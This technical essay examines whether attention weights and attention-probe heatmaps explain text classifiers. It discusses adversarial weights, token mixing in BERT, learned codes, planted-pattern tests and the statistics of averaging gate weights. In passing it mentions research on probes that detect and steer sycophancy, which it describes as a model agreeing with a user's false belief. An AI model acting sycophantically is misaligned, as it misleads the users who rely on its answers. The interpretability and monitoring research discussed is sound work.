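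The adversary's weights did much worse than uniform weights on film review sentences and IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. Their conclusion is convincing if an explanation should point to words that are informative in themselves, but less convincing if it should describe the adversary, which predicts accurately with those weights. The adversary's recurrent network may have moved the evidence into the vectors at the positions it weights heavily. Its heatmap would then correctly show which positions it drew on, even though the words there are of little use to a model without context.

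The anaemia records are an exception, since the adversary's weights worked as well there as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the many positive examples in the data and partly to a small set of predictive words that the adversary could not easily avoid. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original ones than on the other three datasets.

The results vary too much by dataset to support either slogan in general. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which presents the reply's findings to a wider audience, recommends testing attention separately for each task.

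### Removing the part that cannot affect the output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied the same freedom inside BERT. They call attention weights identifiable if the attention head's output determines them uniquely. Each head in BERT combines value vectors of 64 numbers, so a head reading 128 tokens has at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 directions in which its weights can change while still summing to 1 and giving the same output. The possible change can be tiny when one token holds nearly all the weight.

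Their remedy is to split the weights into two parts. If a is the list of weights and V is the matrix whose rows are the transformed token vectors,

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad aV = a^{\perp}V$$

The first part, $a^{\parallel}$, is the projection of the weights onto the directions that V maps to zero, so it has no effect on the output. They call the second part, $a^{\perp}$, effective attention. They compared it with the raw weights on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two were identical, with a correlation of 1, and the correlation fell as passages grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large average weight on separator tokens disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short value vectors.

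Effective attention does not carry over well to a two-class pooled classifier. There, V is a single column of values, and the projection leaves

$$a^{\perp}_t = \frac{\sum_u a_u v_u}{\sum_u v_u^2}\,v_t$$

Each token's effective weight is its value multiplied by a number shared by all tokens. For gate A, the effective weights are 0.32 for "not", −0.21 for "good" and 0 for the other two words. They reproduce the output of −1.38, but they rank the words by value alone, and the gate weights only set the overall scale. Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1, so no softmax gate could have produced these weights.

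Like raw contributions, effective weights depend on the arbitrary constant in the values. Shifting the values by 3, which removed the contribution of "not", also reduces its effective weight to zero. Effective attention is better suited to long vectors, where many directions affect the output, than to the single number that an attention probe often produces.

### What the prediction leaves open

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept in principle Jain and Wallace's requirement that very different weights should not give the same prediction, if explaining a prediction means showing how the whole model gets from input to output. People cannot understand a model from its weights if several very different sets of weights can produce the same prediction. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other explanations exist, but testing plausibility requires human judges, and neither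 paper used any.

The weights a classifier computed are a fact about it, even if other weights would have given the same prediction. In "not a good film", gate A put a weight of 0.61 on "not", but the prediction did not require that weight. With gate B unchanged, a weight of 0.46 on "not" could have produced exactly the same output, and a weight of 0.25 could have produced the same label if the rest had gone to "a" and "film". With a weight of 0.10, the label would have been positive however gate A divided the rest.

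## Whether a weight on a position refers to the word there

Gate A assigns a weight of 0.61 to position 1 of "not a good film". Most readers of a heatmap take this as the weight of the word "not", which is correct only if the vector at that position depends on that word alone. This is true in Jain and Wallace's context-free model, but recurrent and transformer encoders mix information from different words before the gate is applied. For most pooled classifiers, reading a position's weight as a word's weight therefore requires separate evidence.

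### How a full stop can carry a sentence

In a simplified recurrent network, each state is the current word's vector plus 0.9 times the previous state. Suppose it reads "the film was awful .", where "awful" alone would have a value of −4 and the other tokens zero. The value at the full stop is then −3.6. If the gate gives the full stop a weight of 0.9 and the other four tokens 0.025 each, the output is −3.34, and the heatmap highlights the full stop even though the output comes entirely from "awful".

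Multiplying weights by values does not help here, since the full stop also has the largest contribution (−3.24). To credit the words, the mixing has to be undone. If the vector at position t is a sum of word vectors $e_u$ with coefficients $C_{t,u}$, then

$$y = \sum_t a_t\,(w\cdot h_t) = \sum_u \Big(\sum_t a_t\,C_{t,u}\Big)(w\cdot e_u)$$

The inner sum is the total weight that reaches word u by all routes. For "awful" it is 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.835, even though the weight on its own position is only 0.025. Real encoders are not linear, so their coefficients change from text to text. A gradient with respect to the input words is the closest practical substitute.

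In each layer, a transformer adds a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, so the vector at one position can carry information about other words. In BERT, this information comes from both directions. In the language models behind most chatbots, it comes only from earlier tokens. Such a model's vector at "good" in "not a good film" can therefore carry information about "not", and a probe that puts most of its weight on "good" may be detecting the negation.

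According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues found that recurrent classifiers give significant attention to punctuation on several datasets, and concluded that the weights are not plausible explanations. A gate could sensibly put weight on a full stop if the vector at that position summarises the sentence. But some positions receive weight whatever the text contains, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

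### How much of a token survives in deeper layers

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT's 12 layers mix information across tokens, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. In one test, they trained a linear map to recover each input token's vector from the hidden vector at its position, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even at the last layer, the closest match was the right token 93% of the time.

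Their other test asked how much of each deep vector comes from each input token. For the vector $e_j$ at position j and the input token $x_i$, they took the size of the gradient as a share of the total:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
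|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If 58 tokens contributed equally to a vector, each would account for 1.7% of it. At the last layer, a token typically accounts for about six times that share of its own vector, but the other tokens still account for almost nine tenths. Most of that comes from close neighbours, although distant tokens gain influence in the deeper layers. A heatmap over BERT's last layer is therefore often roughly right about the region of the text but less reliable about the exact word.

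The two results are compatible, because a vector can keep a small component that identifies its token while most of it describes the context. Neither test shows which part a classifier uses. A probe computes its value from a single direction in the vector, and at "good" that direction might reflect the word itself or an earlier "not". A developer can check by computing the gradients of the score and the value, separately, at the position with the largest weight, with respect to every input word. Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, so their percentages may not apply to the larger language models that today's attention probes are trained on.

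### The post-mortem "LLMs Explain't"

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) give a more pessimistic account in *LLMs Explain't*. They set out to learn how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog, and expected established methods to reveal it. One of those methods treats the attention weight between two words as a relation between them. It assumes that the vector at each position still represents the input token there, and that attention weights follow the flow of meaningful content.

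They tested whether deep vectors still correspond to their tokens by comparing each vector with its token's original embedding. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two had "dropped substantially". To test whether attention maps show stable relations between words, they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. They conclude that deep vectors no longer correspond to individual tokens and that attention maps cannot be treated as stable relations between words.

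The cosine result supports a weaker claim. If a layer rotated every vector in the same way, similarity to the original embeddings would fall, but no information about the tokens would be lost. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, direct comparison with the input embeddings identified fewer and fewer tokens after layer 4, while the trained linear map still identified 93% at the last layer. Abdelhalim and colleagues also report no figures for either attention test, so readers can't tell how far the similarity fell or how they judged that a map looked structured.

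Their second test undermines the common habit of trusting an attention map because it looks meaningful. If a map looks just as meaningful after the embeddings are scrambled, its appearance is no evidence about the original model. The map could still be accurate, though. Some attention heads may follow position, for example by always attending to the previous token, and their maps would survive the scrambling while still correctly recording what the heads did. The tests also concern attention inside the language model, so only the doubt about whether a deep vector represents its token carries over to a pooled classifier, whose gate takes the same kind of vector as input.

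### What one number per token cannot express

Even if we knew exactly which word each weight refers to, a heatmap would still have only one number per word, so it couldn't show that two words matter together or that their order matters.

Two classifiers have the same gate, which scores "not" and "good" at 2 and every other word at 0. Their heatmaps are therefore identical on every text. They differ only in their values:

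- The counting classifier gives "not" a value of −3 and "good" a value of 2, wherever they occur.
- The pattern classifier gives "not" a value of 0. It gives "good" a value of −1 if "not" came earlier in the text and 2 otherwise.

All other words have a value of zero. The pattern classifier needs an encoder that adds information about "not" to the vectors at later positions, in a direction that affects the value but not the score.

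| Text | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | Counting output | Pattern output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a good film | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| good and not long | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.44 | +0.88 |

The classifiers' gate weights are identical on both texts. Their outputs are also identical on the first text, but they give the second text opposite labels. No study of the gate weights alone, over any number of texts, could tell these classifiers apart.

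Displaying the values distinguishes the two classifiers, since "good" has a value of 2 in the counting classifier and −1 in the pattern classifier. But the cause of the −1 can't be identified from the value alone. It could depend on "not", on "film", or on "good" being the third word. Replacing "not" with a neutral word leaves the value at "good" unchanged in the counting classifier but changes it from −1 to 2 in the pattern classifier, which shows that the −1 depended on "not".

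A developer can turn such edits into a number. With the weights held fixed and neutral words as replacements, let y be the output when both words, only one or neither is present:

$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{not only}} - y_{\text{good only}} + y_{\text{neither}}$$

For the counting classifier, I = −0.44 + 1.32 − 0.88 + 0 = 0, so the two words act independently. For the pattern classifier, I = −0.44 − 0 − 0.88 + 0 = −1.32, so they interact. The weights have to stay fixed because the softmax would otherwise add another interaction. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 such pairs, so anyone displaying interactions needs a hypothesis about which pairs to examine.

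Conjunctions raise a similar problem. Two equally dark words fit a classifier that needs both, and they fit one that would accept either.

Real classifiers learn rules that depend on several tokens together. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore a review's text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone doesn't indicate the label, and neither do the same four tokens scattered across the review. A heatmap can highlight all four, but the reader has to supply the rule that connects them, which is easy for a rating and hard for a rule about grammar or position.

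### Weights that act as a code

A weight may also refer to no word in particular. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a gate highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the classifier can then predict the label by checking which end is highlighted. The paper calls this a combinatorial shortcut because the arrangement of the weights, rather than the highlighted words, carries the label.

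To show that training can produce such a code, they added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The gate could put weight only on these four and on the review's first five words, but it computed its query from the whole review. Since the added tokens are in every review, they can't help predict the label. The table shows the share of the weight that the added tokens received on the training reviews, averaged over ten runs. Uniform weights over the nine positions would give them 44%.

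| Network after the gate | Reviews | Standard training | Random pretraining | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Sum pooling | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

With sum pooling, "A" received 68.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where the weight shifted to "B", "C" and "D". Bai and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed and attribute the pattern to a small chance difference among them. The vector for "A" lies slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three lie slightly closer to "bad". The gate computed a label from the review and encoded it by putting weight on tokens whose fixed vectors were closer to the word matching that label.

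Contributions would not reveal this code, because "A" does supply most of the positive output, and dropping its position from the sum would damage the prediction. Only editing the review would show that the evidence is elsewhere, because replacing the words of praise would move the weight away from "A".

The experiment was unusually likely to produce a code, because the first five words of a review seldom settle its label and the rest of the review could affect the output only through the gate's choice of positions. It shows that codes can arise, but not how often. In an ordinary pooled classifier the query is constant, so the encoder would have to bring the review's content into the vector at "A" before the gate could use it this way, which deep encoders can do.

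Both remedies in the table are meant to stop the later network from learning the code. Random pretraining trains that network with random gate weights, freezes it, and then trains the gate. Reweighted training gives each text the importance P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m is the set of gate weights, so that texts count for less when their weights make the label easier to predict. Random pretraining cut the weight on the added tokens, but it was still at least 13 points higher in negative reviews than in positive ones. Reweighted training nearly removed that difference, which is stronger evidence that the total weight on those tokens no longer indicates the label.

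Bai and colleagues also found codes in L2X, a method that explains a model by selecting a few words from which a second network must predict that model's output. When they gave the selector the output it was meant to explain, it began choosing empty words such as "and". The second network had learned this code but the explained model had not, so on IMDB the explained model could reproduce its own prediction from the ten selected words only 48.8% of the time, down from 89.2%. With random pretraining, the figure was 97.1%.

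*Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech system, C-Gate, that uses tokens as a code on a larger scale. C-Gate passes speech to a language model by representing each short stretch of sound, or frame, as a mixture of 16 tokens from the model's vocabulary. In a test on 84,663 frames of emotional speech, only 70 frames (0.08%) included a token naming an emotion. C-Gate selected 19,997 different tokens, but 43 of them made up half of all selections. The most frequent were fragments such as "CSS", "foundation" and "repeat".

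The selected tokens still carried information about emotion. A simple classifier given only how often each of the 1,000 most common tokens occurred in a recording identified the emotion 63.3% of the time, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most frequent emotion. Setting all 16 weights in every frame to 1/16 lowered the full system's accuracy only from 84.3% to 81.6%. When Hsu and colleagues scrambled which vector belonged to which token, accuracy fell to about 12%. They describe the selected tokens as a learned code for the language model.

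C-Gate is a cautionary analogy for gate heatmaps. In both, people can read the highlighted items as words, but nothing in the training rewards the system for using them according to their meaning. The two differ in that C-Gate's softmax runs over the vocabulary rather than text positions, and its input contains no written words that a weight could refer to.

### Planting a pattern and looking for it

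For ordinary data, nobody knows which words a classifier relies on, so nobody can mark a heatmap right or wrong. Planting a known pattern in the training data removes this obstacle. Bastings and colleagues did so with three kinds of pattern, all built from invented tokens:

- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second, special token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

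They inserted the tokens at random places in copies of real texts, labeled the copies by the rule, and added them to the original training data, increasing its size by 20%. For the two-token patterns, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would be uninformative.

Before judging any explanation, they checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts where only the pattern predicts the label, every recurrent network and BERT model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The models trained on the mixed data must therefore have relied on the planted tokens.

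They then scored each method by its precision, the share of the k planted tokens found among its k highest-ranked tokens. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple patterns. They compared many variants of gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME with a random ranking, but did not test attention weights.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did include attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, and they use a stricter method to force the classifier to rely on the pattern. They first flip labels at random, so that the original text can predict them with at most p* accuracy, and then plant features that match the new labels. Any classifier that does reliably better than p* must be using the planted features. With p* at 50% and 200 test texts, a classifier that ignored them would reach 60% accuracy by luck only about 0.3% of the time.

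The measure is the share of total importance that falls on the planted features, which for a softmax gate is the summed weight on the planted words. It should be close to 1 if nothing else is informative. At best, the attention weights on planted words stood out from those on the words immediately around them. In a parallel test with bird photographs, even the best of five methods, SHAP, assigned only 69% of the importance to planted regions, which covered 40% of the image on average.

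The same test would suit an attention probe with a few adjustments. If k of a text's T tokens are planted, a random ranking has an expected precision of k/T, and uniform weights put k/T of their total on the planted tokens. For a planted pair, that is 10% in a 20-token text and 1% in a 200-token text, so short and long texts need separate baselines. The planted words should be real but rare, because invented words were not in the frozen language model's training data.

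Zhou and colleagues note that a model can legitimately rely on a feature's absence. If a planted word marks only the positive class, a probe may label a text negative because the word is missing, but its softmax weights must still sum to 1 over the words that are present. Planting a different word for each class ensures that every text contains a relevant word for the heatmap to highlight.

When the label depends on the order of two planted tokens, the test can distinguish the positions that receive weight from the words that determine the label. In a language model that reads left to right, no vector before the second planted token can contain the order. A probe could learn the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on that second token, and its precision could be as low as 50%, although editing either token would change the label. If the weight fell on the next full stop instead, precision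 could be zero. Full precision would show that the weights fall on the right words, but swapping the two tokens would reverse the label and could leave both weights unchanged.

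## What is lost when gate weights are averaged

A heatmap covers one text. To learn what a gate responds to in general, analysts average gate weights over texts, gates, training runs or the occurrences of a word. Most gate weights are usually close to zero and a few are very large, so the mean can be a weight that the gate hardly ever produces.

### A word's average weight

Suppose a word occurs 100 times in a dataset, with a weight of 0.001 in 99 occurrences and 0.9 in the other. Its mean weight is 0.010, about ten times the usual weight and a ninetieth of the exceptional one. A second word whose weight is always 0.010 has the same mean.

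| Summary of the 100 weights | 99 of 0.001, one of 0.9 | All 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.009 | 0 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Largest weight | 0.9 | 0.010 |
| Share of weights above 0.5 | 1% | 0% |

The first word's standard error is almost as large as its mean because a single large weight accounts for most of the mean. The usual rough interval of two standard errors either side of the mean runs from −0.008 to 0.028, although no weight can be negative. Resampling does not solve the problem, because about 37% of samples of 100 drawn with replacement from these occurrences miss the large weight and have a mean of 0.001.

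Softmax gates easily produce such numbers. Some gates are nearly one-hot, meaning that they put almost all their weight on one token of each text, and Varre and colleagues' analysis of training gives a reason to expect this. A word's weight is then close to 1 when the word wins and close to 0 otherwise. If it wins in a share p of its n occurrences, the mean is about p, and the standard error as a fraction of the mean is

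$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n\,p}}$$

Reducing the error in a word's average gate weight to a tenth of the mean takes 9,900 occurrences if the word wins 1% of the time and 100 if it wins half the time.

Gates that spread their weight more widely have a milder form of the problem, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a word's scores across its occurrences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and its weights are small enough to leave the softmax's denominator nearly unchanged. The mean weight is then 7.4 (e²) times the median, and only 16% of occurrences have a weight above the mean.

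The median gate weight describes the typical occurrence but does not show a single weight of 0.9, which may have determined a label. An analyst can report upper quantiles, such as the 90th and 99th percentiles, alongside the median and read the texts with the largest weights.

For nearly one-hot gates, another useful measure is the share of texts containing a word in which that word has the largest weight. If "awful" ranks first in 40 of the 50 reviews that contain it, its share is 80%. If "the" also ranks first in 40 reviews but occurs in 990, its share is 4%. This share means little for a nearly uniform gate, where the top token's weight is barely larger than the others.

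Such a count would help test a claim in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In one example, its attention probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeats the user's answer. The paper cites this example to help explain why the attention probe's direction steered sycophancy better than directions from mean pooling. One example can't show how often the probe does this, so the share of replies in which the answer token gets the most weight would test the explanation more directly.

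### Why errors should be resampled by text

The weights in a text sum to 1, so several occurrences of a word in the same text are not independent observations. Suppose a word occurs twice in each of 100 reviews, and the gate gives one occurrence a weight of 0.8 and the other 0. The word's mean weight is 0.4 in every review, so a different sample of these reviews would give the same estimate. Treating the 200 occurrences as independent would still give a standard error of 0.028.

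The standard error can also come out too small. If a word occurs five times in each of 20 reviews, and its weights are equal within a review but differ between reviews, the data contain 20 independent observations, not 100, and the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Resampling whole texts handles both cases. The analyst draws texts with replacement, keeps every occurrence of the word in each drawn text, and recomputes the mean for each resample.

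The analyst also has to decide whether to weight occurrences or texts equally. Suppose a word occurs once in one review, with a weight of 0.5, and nine times in another, with a weight of 0.01 each time. The mean over occurrences is 0.059. Summing the word's weights within each review gives 0.5 and 0.09, so the mean over reviews is 0.295. Both means depend on text length, since tokens in short texts have a higher uniform baseline.

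### How much of the variation belongs to the word

A table of word averages is informative if a word's weights vary little compared with the differences between words. Let $a_{w,i}$ be the weight at occurrence i of word w, $n_w$ the number of its occurrences, $\bar a_w$ its mean weight and $\bar a$ the mean over all tokens. The total variation splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{w,i}(a_{w,i}-\bar a)^2 = \sum_w n_w(\bar a_w-\bar a)^2 + \sum_{w,i}(a_{w,i}-\bar a_w)^2$$

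The variance of the gate weights is the sum of the variance between words and the variance between occurrences of the same word. Dividing the first by the total gives the share that word identity explains. Knowing the word is almost enough to know the weight if this share is near 1, but the word averages leave out nearly all of the variation if it is near 0.

The same word can get different softmax weights in different texts even when its gate score depends only on the word. If gate A always scores "good" at 1, the weight of "good" is 0.225 in "not a good film" but 0.576 in "a good film", because the second softmax does not include "not". Decomposing the gate scores instead of the weights removes this effect of the neighbouring words. A shift shared by all scores in a text changes no weight but would still count as variation within words, so the analysis should include a separate term for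 each text.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gives an example where word averages are informative. Wang trained language models with an extra gate on the value vectors inside each attention head. One version, the norm gate, multiplies each value vector v by

$$g = \sigma\!\left(8\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt d}-\tau\right)\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid, d is the number of entries in the vector and τ is a threshold learned for each head. These gate values are not softmax weights over positions, so tokens do not compete for a fixed total.

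Wang collected the gate values for 262,000 tokens in a model with 124 million parameters, and token identity explained 81% of the variance in those values. Commas, full stops, newlines and articles averaged between 0.36 and 0.43, while words such as "not", "which" and "will" averaged between 0.50 and 0.56. These averages show that the gate mainly reduces the vectors of frequent structural tokens.

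Rare tokens inflate the 81% figure. A token that occurs only once has no variation around its own mean, so all of its variation counts as explained. When Wang included only tokens seen at least 50 times, the share was between 70% and 75% across the four gated models. The share also differed by layer, from 87–96% in the first three layers to 40–60% in the fourth and fifth.

Even a high share does not mean that the gate gives each word a fixed weight. Wang added interference from other texts to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors, at 0.4 times the head's typical vector length. The model's loss rose by 0.110 without a gate but by only 0.042 with the norm gate. The interference changed the vectors without changing the tokens, so a fixed value for each word can't explain the smaller increase. In ordinary text, a vector's length usually varies with its token, so the word averages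 work well there.

Averaging the gate values also hides how selective the gate is. The norm gate's average in this model, weighted by attention, was 0.46, which could mean that it roughly halves every vector or that it passes some and blocks others. To distinguish these, Wang measured the standard deviation of the gate values among the vectors that a single token attends to. It was 0.177, compared with 0.054 in a model with 10 million parameters, so the larger model's gate was more selective.

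In *More Expressive Feedforward Layers*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a different kind of gate varies across tokens. Their gates mix several activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside a network's layers, in proportions that depend on the token. They scaled each token's gate weights to sum to 1, computed the variance of each function's share across tokens, and divided the average variance by that of random gates. If every token received the same mixture, the ratio would be zero and averaging would lose nothing. Across 12 layers, the ratio ranged from 0.18 to 1.08 and averaged 0.49.

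The ratio does not separate variation between words from variation between occurrences of the same word, so it can't justify a table of word averages. They also trained networks with one learned mixture for all tokens, which tests more directly whether the variation is useful. In the simpler of the two layer designs, the fixed mixture raised the loss by 0.003 compared with a standard activation function, while the token-dependent mixture lowered it by 0.015.

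A developer could run a similar test on a pooled classifier without retraining it, by replacing each token's gate score with that word's average score and recomputing the softmax and the output. If the predictions on new texts stay the same, the word averages keep the information from the gate that affects the classifier's predictions. As with shuffled weights, unchanged predictions could also mean that the classifier hardly depends on the weights, so the developer should try uniform weights too.

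### Averaging over gates

In "not a good film", averaging gates A and B gives "good" a weight of 0.417 and "not" a weight of 0.346, although removing "not" reverses the label. The average counts both gates equally, but gate A's values range from −3 to 2 and gate B's only from 0 to 1. If every value in gate B were a hundred times smaller, gate B would have almost no effect on the output, but the averaged heatmap would be the same.

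Averaging over gates would be safe if the gates had the same value $v_t$ at each position. The output would then be

$$y = b+\sum_t v_t\sum_g a_{g,t}$$

and only the total weight at each position would matter. Attention probes with several gates learn separate values for each gate, so this condition does not generally hold.

One improvement is to count each gate in proportion to how widely its values vary within the text:

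$$\sigma_g = \sqrt{\sum_t a_{g,t}\,(v_{g,t}-y_g)^2}$$

where $y_g$ is the gate's output. This gives 2.12 for gate A and 0.38 for gate B. The averaged weight is then 0.530 for "not" and 0.283 for "good". Adding a constant to a gate's values does not change this spread. The result still has no sign, however, so it can't replace the summed contributions.

Averaging also makes gates look less selective than they are. A common measure of how widely a gate spreads its weight is the entropy,

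$$H(a) = -\sum_t a_t\ln a_t$$

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln T when the weights are uniform. Gates A and B each have an entropy of 1.05, or 76% of the maximum for four tokens. Their averaged weights have an entropy of 1.23, or 88%. The difference of 0.18 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two gates, the measure that Jain and Wallace used for adversarial weights. A flat averaged heatmap can therefore come from sharp gates that select different tokens.

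EleutherAI avoided this by computing the entropy separately for each text and gate before averaging over the test set. It compared this entropy with that of uniform weights over a text of the same length. The ratio of the two generally rose from one gate to two and again from two to eight on both collections of datasets, but it varied considerably between datasets.

An average entropy still can't show how many gates are selective. One gate at 50% of the maximum entropy and seven at 100% average about 94%, the same as eight gates at 94%. Since the gates of EleutherAI's probes start out nearly uniform, the rise in average entropy could come partly from extra gates that training hardly changed, or from every gate becoming flatter because the task was split among them. Plotting the gates separately would distinguish these explanations.

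A single gate's entropy can also be misleading in long texts. In a 501-token text where one token has half the weight and the others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 3.80, or 61% of the maximum. A gate that spreads its weight equally over about 45 tokens has the same entropy. Reporting the largest weight alongside the entropy would distinguish the two cases.

### Averages that agree across language models

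Some averages over attention heads are remarkably stable. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 language models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. In these models, each attention head produces a new set of weights for every position it computes. They averaged the weights that each input token receives, multiplied by the length of the vector that the head takes from it:

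$$m_s^{(h)} = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}A_{s,t}^{(h)}\,\lVert W_O^{(h)}v_s\rVert$$

Here $A_{s,t}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head h gives to input position s when computing position t, n is the number of tokens, and $W_O^{(h)}v_s$ is the transformed value vector. Summing over all heads gives one number per token, which they call the per-token marginal attention.

After removing the average effect of position, they compared each model's ranking of a document with the consensus of the other models. The correlation over 850 documents was 0.87, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Agreement was similar when they left out the vector lengths, and when they left out punctuation and spaces.

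This average does not explain what a particular model did, even when it is similar across models. If two models have nearly the same marginal attention but predict different next words, marginal attention can't explain why their predictions differ. Maiorca and colleagues describe it as a property of the text, independent of the model.

Gate weights combined with the lengths of the value vectors do contain information about influence. In one small model, their average correlation with a measure of how strongly the outputs react to small changes in each token was 0.635 over 85 documents, and 0.534 without the vector lengths. However, this measure covers a token's influence on all the model's later outputs, whereas a classifier's heatmap is supposed to explain one label.

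Summing over tokens gives each head's share of the model's total marginal attention. Averaging these shares over texts loses little, because they barely change from one text to another. After heads were grouped by depth, a model's shares on one half of the documents correlated at 0.99 with its shares on the other half. The correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37.

A stable average can still be wrong for a task. Maiorca and colleagues used the head shares to decide how much stored text each head should keep when memory is limited. Shares computed while the model reads a document were stable, but memory budgets based on them consistently did worse than a baseline with no fixed budget.

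Budgets were better when computed from a second pass in which the model repeats the document, since the attention weights from that pass show what it needs to retrieve. These budgets also used the largest value-weighted attention across positions instead of the mean, because a token that is needed even once must be kept. With 16-fold compression, the new budgets raised one model's score on a long-text benchmark from 46.5 to 73.3.

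These results don't show that averaging each attention probe's gates would give similar weights across probes. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smaller models in the comparison, has 336 heads trained to predict text, while a probe has perhaps eight gates trained for a single label. A probe gate also produces only one set of weights per text, so there are no output positions to average over. The different-document control would still work for probes, and would show whether two probes weight a particular text similarly or merely favour the same positions in every text.

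### Averaging over training runs

The gates of a pooled classifier have no fixed order. Suppose one training run produces gate A as gate 1 and gate B as gate 2, and a second run produces the same gates in the opposite order. The two classifiers make identical predictions. Averaging over the runs gives both gate 1 and gate 2 weights of 0.417 for "good" and 0.346 for "not", so the table would show two identical gates that neither run produced.

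Eight gates can appear in 40,320 different orders, so analysts have to match gates across runs before averaging them. They can measure the divergence between each gate in one run and each gate in another on the same texts, then use a standard assignment algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total. In the example, the correct pairs have a divergence of 0 and the wrong ones 0.18. Comparing the terms a(v − y) instead of the weights would also distinguish gates that weight the same words but push the output in opposite directions.

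Some gates in one run may have no match in another, for instance if one run uses two gates for what another does with one. A reasonable rule is to average a pair only if its gates differ less from each other than from the other gates in their own runs, and to list the rest separately. Maiorca and colleagues had the same problem with attention heads, which don't correspond between models, so they compared heads in ten groups by depth.

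A probe with a single gate needs no matching, but its weights may still differ between runs, as they did on some datasets when Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their classifiers. An averaged heatmap hides these differences. If "not" gets a weight of 0.9 in one run and "good" gets 0.9 in another, the classifier appears to divide its attention between them. Showing each token's range across runs would reveal that most of the weight falls on one word in each run.

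Standardising the weights before averaging makes such disagreements harder to judge. After subtracting the mean weight and dividing by the standard deviation, gate A's weight on "not" becomes 1.67. In an almost uniform gate, with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the first word's weight becomes 1.41. A run with nearly equal weights would then affect the averaged colours almost as much as a run with very unequal ones.

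Token contributions can be averaged over runs without matching gates between runs, because each contribution is a sum over gates and does not depend on their order. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* averages the scores of three single-gate probes. If those scores are the probes' linear outputs, their average equals the output of one probe with three gates and every value divided by three. The averaged contributions then add up to the averaged score, apart from the bias.

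Analysts have to multiply the weights by the values before averaging. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 2 in one run, and a weight of 0.1 and a value of −2 in another. Its average contribution is 0.8, but its average weight times its average value is zero. Averaging can also hide contributions that cancel out. If a word contributes +0.5 in half its occurrences and −0.5 in the other half, its mean contribution is zero, so analysts should report the average absolute contribution as well.

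Performance figures from repeated runs are easier to find than comparisons of weights. In their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe architecture with 100 different random seeds and selected the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with choosing the seed with the median validation loss, this reduced test loss, a weighted average of error rates, by a mean of 0.008 across architectures. The median reduction was 0.003, since a few architectures benefited much more than the rest and raised the mean.

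Architecture mattered more than seed. With each architecture's median seed, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a linear probe with mean pooling. For some probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens, the spread between seeds was so wide that Kramár and colleagues plotted those probes separately. They also found that the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had selected.

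Even with several runs, a mean can depend mostly on one of them. Wang used three random seeds to train a 350-million-parameter model with a mechanism that lets attention heads withhold part of their weight. The loss improved by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, a mean of 0.0103 with a standard error of 0.0084. The mean is about four times the median because the second run accounts for 87% of the total improvement.

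None of these spreads measures how stable the gate weights are, since two probes with the same loss can weight different tokens. A developer who already trains 100 probes from different seeds to select one could run them all on a few hundred stored texts and count how often they agree on the highest-weighted token. If agreement is low, the selected probe's heatmap depends on which seed happened to do best on the validation data.

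## How position and text length shape the weights

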